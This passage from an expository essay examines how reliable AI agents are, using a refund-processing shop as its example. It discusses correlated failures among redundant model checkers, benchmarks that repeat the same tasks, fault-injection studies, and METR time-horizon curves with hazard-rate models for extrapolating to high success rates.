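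*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another x hours is t/(t + x). A system that has completed 30,000 tasks without a failure therefore has only an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one. Greater confidence requires a stronger prior belief, which needs its own evidence.

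That evidence could come from experience with similar products, good development practice, or an analysis of how the system's parts work together. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining such sources lets engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but they don't think it is enough to justify the most demanding targets. Mathematical proof can help where a program's correct behavior can be specified exactly. "Never pay more than $200 on one order" is an exact rule, unlike any instruction for answering an angry customer, and the tool that enforces it is small enough to check thoroughly. If the tool reliably enforces the limit, the agent itself doesn't need to meet an extreme reliability target for avoiding large overpayments.

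Aviation regulators require stricter development and checking of software as the consequences of a fault get worse, rather than a measured failure rate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he argues, merely following a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Agents with modest reliability targets and cheap, automatically graded tests seem like good candidates for quantification.

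### Chains, backups and votes

If testing can't show that one component is reliable enough, engineers can try to combine several. For components that fail independently, with failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the basic formulas are:

- **Series**, where every component has to work: P(success) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …
- **Parallel**, where one working component is enough: P(failure) = p₁ × p₂ × …
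- **Majority of three**, each with failure probability p: P(failure) = 3p² − 2p³

If failures are independent, a chain of five agents that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds about 95% of the time, and two checkers that each miss 1% of errors both miss only 0.01%. Under the same assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, a majority vote among them fails on about three in a trillion.

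These figures collapse if the components tend to fail together. When two checkers each fail with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is:

**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

| Correlation | Both checkers miss the error | Share of one checker's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 90% |

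A correlation of 0.3 sounds mild, but it makes joint failure 31 times as likely as it would be with independent checkers.

Checkers developed independently can still tend to miss the same errors, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 3.2% of the agent's errors are hard to spot, and each checker independently misses 31% of those and none of the rest. Each checker then misses about 1% of all errors, and both miss about 0.31%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general theory in 1985. The probability that both checkers miss an error exceeds the product of their individual miss rates by the variance in difficulty from case to case, so independent development produces independent failures only if every case is equally hard.

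Several components can also fail at once for one shared reason, such as an outdated policy file that every checker reads. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. In a simple model, a fixed share of each component's failures is common. If each checker misses 1% of errors and 30% of those misses are common, then at least 0.3% of errors get past all the checkers, however many the shop adds, and a third or tenth checker has almost no effect.

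In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program independently, then ran all of them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

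Those programs failed often enough for researchers to measure how often they failed together. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot show independence in highly reliable systems. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion hours, more than 300 times too low.

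### Shared errors between language models

Language models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so they might be expected to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this on two public sets of multiple-choice results. One covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the other covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models in the first set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 60% and 33%.

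Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the hope that better models will make better checks on each other. However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so agreeing more often than random guessing would predict is a low bar. And if the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will agree on answers that the key wrongly marks as errors. Kim and colleagues' measure also gives the chance that two models fail in the same way, not the chance that both fail. Failing in the same way matters for a vote because two matching wrong answers can outvote a right one.

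Companies often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that grading models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. Using a different kind of grader may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated. Shared training or an overly literal reading of the scoring rules could be the cause. Errors in the human ratings may also contribute, and the data can't separate these explanations.

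### Agents that fail together

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured joint failure in agents directly. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as calculating an order or applying a refund policy, in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code, not a language model, checked whether each agent had followed its rules. The first agent always used the model Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model for 6,000 tasks, a smaller model from the same company for another 6,000, and a model from another company for the remaining 6,000.

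| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both failed, if independent | Both failed, observed | Share of first agent's failures that the second shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37% | 15% | 36% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B, same company | 51% | 20% | 38% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B, another company | 37% | 14% | 33% | 87% |

When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two agents on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed, so the second agent was almost useless as a backup. Ministral, one of two replacements for the second copy, shared even more of the first agent's failures, but mainly because it is weaker and fails on half of all tasks. On a measure that corrects for different failure rates, both replacements' failures were significantly less associated with the first agent's than a second copy's were. Changing the company as well as the model made no reliable difference.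 The researchers tried only one model of each kind, so their results don't settle whether buying from several vendors is worthwhile.

The handoff may explain part of the overlap, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's work harder. It can't explain all of it, because in a smaller experiment, agents that used the same model and received the same tasks separately still failed together on about 83% of the tasks on which either failed. A more serious limit is that the models were small and failed more than a third of the time. The second agent was also doing its own part of the task rather than reviewing the first agent's work, and a reviewer might do better.

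Correlated failures make a backup less reliable than multiplying the success rates would predict, but they make a chain of handoffs more reliable. With two copies of the model, multiplication predicts that both agents will succeed on 38% of tasks, but they actually did so on 60%. If the agents fail on the same tasks, there are more tasks on which both succeed.

If a company can't assume that its agents fail independently, their individual success rates prove little about how often they will all succeed. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, all four could succeed together on anywhere from none to 75% of them. Measuring how often smaller groups of the agents succeed together narrows the range. In a test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, four agents all succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. Using the records of single agents and pairs, the researchers could guarantee a joint success rate of only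 25%, with 95% confidence. Adding records of groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%. These guarantees hold only for the models, tasks and arrangement they tested.

### When a second agent helps

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, divide the risk of a wrong decision into the risk that would remain even if an agent used its information as well as possible and the extra risk from using that information badly. A reviewer who rereads the same reports can reduce only the extra risk. Reducing the remaining risk requires new information, for example from the original record.

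Suppose a summary of a refund request fits four orders equally well. Agents will pick the right order 25% of the time, no matter how many of them reread the summary. If one of them can ask the database whether the customer means the first order, the chance of success doubles to 50%, because the agent either gets a yes or guesses among the other three. Ao and colleagues prove a general version of this limit in a model that assumes all reports are accurate. Real agents also pass on false reports, which checking the source might correct but rereading can't.

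Voting helps if the agents make different mistakes and nobody knows which agent is best. In the experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87 runs and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 90, while GPT-5-mini never failed. A majority vote of the three was wrong once in 90 runs. It corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have worked at least as well. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, but the experiment tested only nine substances, so that could easily be luck.

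The vote's only wrong result came after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard. This shows that the voting mechanism can itself fail. If it fails with probability v, and the agents outvote the right answer with probability q, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)q. Adding agents can reduce q but not v. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a voting mechanism with a 5% failure rate would remove most of the vote's advantage over Gemini alone.

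Extra checkers also block more valid work. If two checkers each wrongly block 2% of valid refunds, independently of each other, and either can stop a payment, nearly 4% of customers with valid refunds have to wait.

For the refund shop, a second copy of the same model is the easiest reviewer to add, but probably one of the weakest. The agent makes 800 errors a year. If the second copy shared 92% of them, the rate in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, it would catch only 64. The shop would likely do better with a reviewer that opens the order and bank records itself, or with an automatic check of account numbers.

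## Experiments that run the same task many times

An agent that fails a test task once may fail it every time, or it may have failed by chance. One attempt isn't enough to tell, but most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) count only one attempt per task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares six earlier agent benchmarks and finds that only τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, measures whether an agent gets the same result on repeated attempts.

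Suppose the refund shop tests two agents on 100 requests and runs each request many times. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every request. A steady agent always handles the same 90 requests correctly and always fails on the other 10. Researchers describe the difference with *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, and *pass@k*, the probability that it succeeds in at least one.

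| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |

The steady agent, which fails the same tasks every time, is easier to manage than the erratic one, whose failures vary from run to run. If the steady agent's 10 failures are all partial returns, the shop can send partial returns to a clerk and let the agent do the rest. No such rule works for the erratic agent. But if a program can check an answer before the agent acts on it, the erratic agent is better, because a second try raises its success rate to 99%, while the steady agent stays at 90%. The check has to come first because retrying doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong customer.

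### The Princeton experiment

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and an answer counts only if it matches the official one. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent helps a simulated customer, for example by changing a booking or issuing a refund, and passes if it leaves the airline's database in the right state. The paper used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

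Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reran the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call, and with changes to the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, check the records for broken rules.

The researchers set the models' temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They acknowledge that the results may overstate how consistent agents are in use, because companies often run agents at higher temperatures.

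Figures from earlier preprints of the study differ from the final ones. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old consistency formula gave a task a score of zero if its five runs didn't all have the same result. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or in copies online. The team fixed these problems and added newer models.

### Consistency

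If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

**(2p − 1)²**

The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over all tasks, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

The 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency. With five runs per task, this means two runs of the same task had different outcomes on 8% to 28% of tasks. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, scored 0.85. The least accurate, which succeeded on 17%, scored 0.80, because an agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent.

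Consistency is not entirely independent of capability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions of reliability that way. An agent with 50% accuracy can have a consistency score anywhere from 0 to 1, while an agent with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64. Some of the gain in consistency at high accuracy is therefore automatic, which makes its small size more striking.

The researchers also compared the actions agents took in different runs. One score measures how closely the runs matched in how often the agent used each type of action. Another measures how closely they matched in the order of actions, by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. The agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 on types but only 0.58 to 0.78 on order. A refund agent with this pattern would look up the order and read the policy on every run, but might sometimes issue the refund before reading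 the policy. The cost and time of a task also varied, typically by 21% to 39% of the average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Running a task five times gives little information about how an agent would do over 20 runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 invented business tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, banking IT and staff support 20 times each. After every run, a program checked the company's records and rejected the run if it found wrong, missing or extra changes. They report the following results for three of the 14 off-the-shelf models they tested. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

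| Model | Average success | Succeeded in all 20 runs | Share of successes on tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Opus 5 is closer to the steady agent than its drop from 66.5% average success to 47.5% of tasks completed in all 20 runs suggests. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. Qwen is closer to the erratic agent. It solved 11% of tasks every time, never solved another 11%, and solved the remaining 78% only some of the time. Kimi trails Opus 5 by 9 points on average success but by 30 points on the share of tasks completed every time, so comparing only the averages would greatly understate the difference between them.

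Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, a language model that may word its replies differently from run to run. Success rates also depend on the type of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail runs and 8% of insurance runs, so a good record in one would be almost no help in predicting performance in the other.

### Predictability

An agent that fails one request in ten does less damage if it knows which one. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in three ways, using the agent's stated confidence:

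- **Calibration** compares confidence with results. The researchers sort tasks into groups by confidence, then calculate 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the group × |success rate − average confidence|). An agent that succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence is well calibrated.
- **Discrimination** is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.
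- **The Brier score** reflects both. It is 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

If an agent reports 70% confidence in every refund decision and gets 70% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the shop cannot use its confidence to choose which refunds to check.

Calibration improved a lot in newer models, especially Anthropic's, and ranged from 0.36 to 0.93 across the 15 agents. But an agent can become better calibrated just by succeeding more often, without getting any better at judging its own work. The agent that scored 0.36 was also the least accurate, succeeding on 17% of tasks. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 81%. The agent that scored 0.93 succeeded on 75% of tasks, which on the same assumption implies an average confidence of about 82%. The two agents may therefore have been about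 equally confident and differed mainly in accuracy. The assumption doesn't hold for every agent, since Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA, but on τ-bench the researchers found severe overconfidence in all of them.

Discrimination ranged only from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent was one of two that scored 0.54. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones on τ-bench. On GAIA, newer models showed no clear improvement, and some of the most recent did worse.

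This limits one inexpensive way to raise the catch probability. Suppose the shop has a clerk review the 10% of refunds the agent is least confident about. If the agent's confidence is no better than guessing, the clerk sees about 10% of the errors. For every model except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, setting aside low-confidence cases on τ-bench, which includes refunds, was hardly better than setting aside random ones.

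The shop would often do better to rely on the agent's test record than on its confidence. An agent that gave its average accuracy, a, as its confidence on every task would get a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). For the most accurate agent, that score would be 0.84, but its actual score was only 0.81. According to Princeton University's figures, 12 of the 15 agents scored worse than they would have with this constant guess.

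### Safety

By safety, Rabanser and colleagues mean how often an agent breaks set rules and how serious the violations are:

**safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)**

The rules for τ-bench include charging and refunding the right amount, checking the customer's identity and not cancelling anything without permission. GPT-4o flags violations and grades their severity, which becomes a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

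Newer models broke far fewer rules. The least accurate agent broke rules on 33% of tasks, compared with 1% for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They recommend making safety a requirement that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores. One agent in the study had a safety score of 0.98 even though it broke a rule on 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.55. At that rate, the refund shop would have 800 violations a year.

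The formula resembles the harm formula, but its severities are closer to the ranks in a priority score. The worst violation counts as only four times as bad as the mildest. The instructions given to GPT-4o place exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale. The conversion then gives it a weight of 0.5, twice that of an ordinary wrong answer, a ratio few customers would agree with.

Relying on GPT-4o is also risky, as the researchers acknowledge, and they plan to have people check its judgements. If newer agents break rules in subtler ways that an older model misses, the real drop in violations is smaller than the measured one. This affects only the safety scores, because the benchmarks grade success by matching answers and database records.

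### Robustness and broken tools

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy the most, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The rewordings imitate how people type, such as "latest census pls". GPT-4o wrote them, and it may not always have preserved the meaning. In one published example, which used a stronger rewording setting than the main results, a traveller's "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me", three in total. An agent given that version could reasonably fail to check them in.

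Faults in the tools seemed to matter much less, and eight of the 15 agents scored a perfect 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with changes in phrasing. This may be partly because the test was easy. In their published pseudocode, the program that creates the faults also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiment ran this way, only about one in ten faults reached the agent, affecting about 2% of all tool calls. Nine in ten of the faults were also explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection, which an agent can notice just by reading the error message.

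Engineers have long tested systems by deliberately introducing faults, a practice called *fault injection*. Several 2026 studies tested agents this way and found that they performed much worse when the faults were less obvious.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six smaller models on 24 tasks, including travel booking, trading and handling support tickets, for 1,920 trials in total. In most trials, he broke one tool call. Either the agent got an explicit error, or the tool appeared to work but returned a false value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. A language model that wasn't told which trials contained faults judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both judged.

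| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91% |
| A plausible wrong value | 59% |
| No injected fault | 27% |

The last row gives a baseline, because agents sometimes report problems when there is no fault. An explicit error raised the detection rate 65 percentage points above that baseline, while a wrong value raised it only 32. Telling the agent to check every result made no difference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults less often than similar models that don't, but they changed their plans more often and recovered about equally well overall.

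Missing a wrong value didn't always ruin the task. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left everything in the same state as in a run without a fault. Two fault-free runs matched only 63% of the time. Removing a tool cut the match rate to 40%, but the false values had no clear effect. With so much ordinary variation between runs and only 24 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

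*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar split with five agent set-ups and twelve types of fault. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 tests when tools failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when tools returned bad data. However, the agent that used a DeepSeek model passed up to 9 of 10 tests with bad data.

Faults can also affect the language model's replies, which may arrive truncated or empty. Tan, Sun and colleagues built AgentChaos (2026) to create such faults and tested 65 variants on five agent systems and four language models. In the worst case, the success rate fell by about 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty replies did more damage than the most drastic faults because they passed unnoticed from one step to the next. Attempts to diagnose truncation as the cause succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

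For the refund shop, a lookup tool that returns last month's price is therefore more dangerous than a payment tool that crashes. The agent can't be relied on to notice the error, but a program that compares the refund with the original payment would catch it, however plausible the price looked. The shop could start by testing faults that have occurred elsewhere. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based the faults it tested on incidents in 1,774 public code repositories for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

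### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score, using the Brier score to measure predictability. They found that this reliability score improved only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

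| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% | 17–80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% | 67–99% |
| **Overall reliability** | **0.69** | **0.85** | **0.69–0.87** |

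Raw accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare because their scales differ. An agent that fails 83% of its tasks still gets 0.69 for reliability, which leaves later agents little room to improve. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the worst agents' score and a perfect score the best agents have closed, which is 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Reliability still lags, but by less than a graph of the raw scores suggests. More accurate agents were also usually more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the 15 agents. Some of that correlation results from the formulas for consistency and the Brier score.

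Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about agents in general, as the researchers concede. The τ-bench result is based on only 26 airline tasks, so a single task can change it by almost 4 percentage points. The larger study by Li and colleagues supports the narrower claim that agents are much less consistent than their average success rates suggest, but it can't confirm the trend because it doesn't track the same measures over time.

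Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and runs its loop. This is a serious limit because AgentChaos reports that the design of the surrounding system determined how well agents withstood faults, and that the designs ranked in the same order for all four models. A company might therefore gain more reliability from a better scaffold than from a better model, but the Princeton results can't show whether it would.

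Weighting the dimensions equally is also a choice. The agent ranked seventh overall has the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, but its robustness of 0.99 makes up for it. A shop that cares about treating customers equally would rank it much lower. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or drop a dimension that doesn't suit them. Users of a brainstorming tool, for example, might drop consistency because a tool that produced the same ideas every time wouldn't be much use.

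A more fundamental objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but call it practically vacuous, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until models are perfect, they argue, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and only one of them may be safe to use.

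Their reply is more convincing for some dimensions than for others. High accuracy guarantees high consistency, even when the accuracy isn't perfect. An agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 for consistency, and its pass^8 can't be lower than 92%. But such an agent may still fail to flag the 1% of its answers that are wrong, and those errors may be serious. At 20,000 refunds a year, it would make 200 errors, and discrimination, which would help a clerk find them, is among the measures that have improved least.

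## How failure grows with the length of a task

A clerk can process a refund in a few minutes, while moving the shop's order records to a new database would take a skilled programmer a full day. An agent has to get far more things right to move the records than to issue a refund, and an early mistake, such as reading euros as dollars, can spoil everything after it. How much of this work the shop can leave unattended depends on how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

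### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an agent completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on each task, and a program scores the results. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

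A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so we can't infer much from them about how well agents handle refunds.

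Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that few of the test's tasks were hard enough to show the model's limits. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

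On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

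How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what any one agent can do.

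### Why half the time isn't enough

An agent that succeeds half the time can be useful to a programmer who checks everything it produces, but it is close to useless if nobody checks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter, but no 99% horizons. METR explains that measuring those would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

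METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can score all of them, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to METR's own admission that very few of them punish mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. If these estimates are right, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was around three hours, well short of the 16 hours that METR measured months earlier. The two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI had to estimate both the length of its tasks and how often the agents succeeded, so Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes too far in taking such data as proof that the benchmarks mislead. Still, if a company plans around the benchmark figure,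 its agents could do worse than it expects.

### A constant chance of failure

To get from a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon, someone has to assume how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest assumption. An agent's *hazard rate* is its chance of failing in the next moment, given that it hasn't failed so far. Ord suggested that this rate stays the same throughout a task, with each moment measured in human time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then:

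**S(t) = 2^(−t/T)**

T is the 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours completes 50% of 8-hour tasks, 25% of 16-hour tasks and 12.5% of 24-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The formula would hold if a task were a chain of small steps, each with the same independent risk of failure, and the agent had to get every step right. The steps don't have to be visible. In the model, an hour's work carries the same risk whether it consists of one long job or sixty short ones.

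Solving for the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p gives T × log₂(1/p), where T is the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that can do a programmer's full 8-hour day of work half the time would therefore be 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person about 7 minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on jobs that take about 42 seconds.

Ord also calculated how far 99% reliability lags behind 50% reliability. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or six doublings behind it. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, the lag is about four years. If they double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, it is about two years.

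The evidence for this model was modest from the start. Ord checked it against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes and whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio was 0.25, below the model's prediction of 0.32. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, which changed the horizons to roughly 20 and 55 minutes. The ratio is now about 0.36, above the prediction, although no one reran the agent.

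### A falling chance of failure

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts that wear out. With T still as the 50% horizon, it can be written:

**S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)**

The extra number, k, is called the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for an ageing car part. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

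Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. More capable models had lower hazards overall but no consistent difference in shape. After seeing these results, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded by the shape being significantly below 1 for every model, rather than by the better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

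Of two agents with the same 50% horizon, one with a falling hazard does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones, because more of its failures come early. With a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a shape parameter of 0.7, an agent completes 32% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But it fails 15% of one-hour tasks instead of 8%, and its 99% horizon is about 1.1 minutes instead of 7.

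METR itself fits neither of these curves. It uses the log-logistic curve:

**S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)**

In the table, β is 0.86, chosen so that METR's curve agrees with the Weibull at 80% as well as at 50%.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 35 min | 1 h 35 min |
| 90% | 73 min | 33 min | 37 min |
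| 99% | 7 min | 1.1 min | 2.2 min |
| 99.9% | 42 s | 2.5 s | 9 s |

All three curves give nearly the same 50% horizon because METR has many tasks on which agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and any reasonable curve has to pass through the middle of those results. The 99% horizon depends on how often agents fail at very short tasks, where failures are too rare for the data to determine the curve. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate at a single length is below 1% takes about 300 different tasks without a failure. METR's larger public set has only 228 tasks, spread over all lengths.

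The Weibull and the log-logistic differ only twofold at 99% in the table because they were matched at 80%. Ord reports a 20-fold gap between the curves fitted to the real data. The fit does not settle which curve to use, since each fitted better for half of the 14 models Hamilton compared. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes more broadly that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

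All of these curves may be wrong for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. If this finding holds, trying to make an agent more reliable by giving it 3-minute tasks instead of 30-minute ones might prevent far fewer failures than the table suggests.

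### Easy tasks and hard tasks

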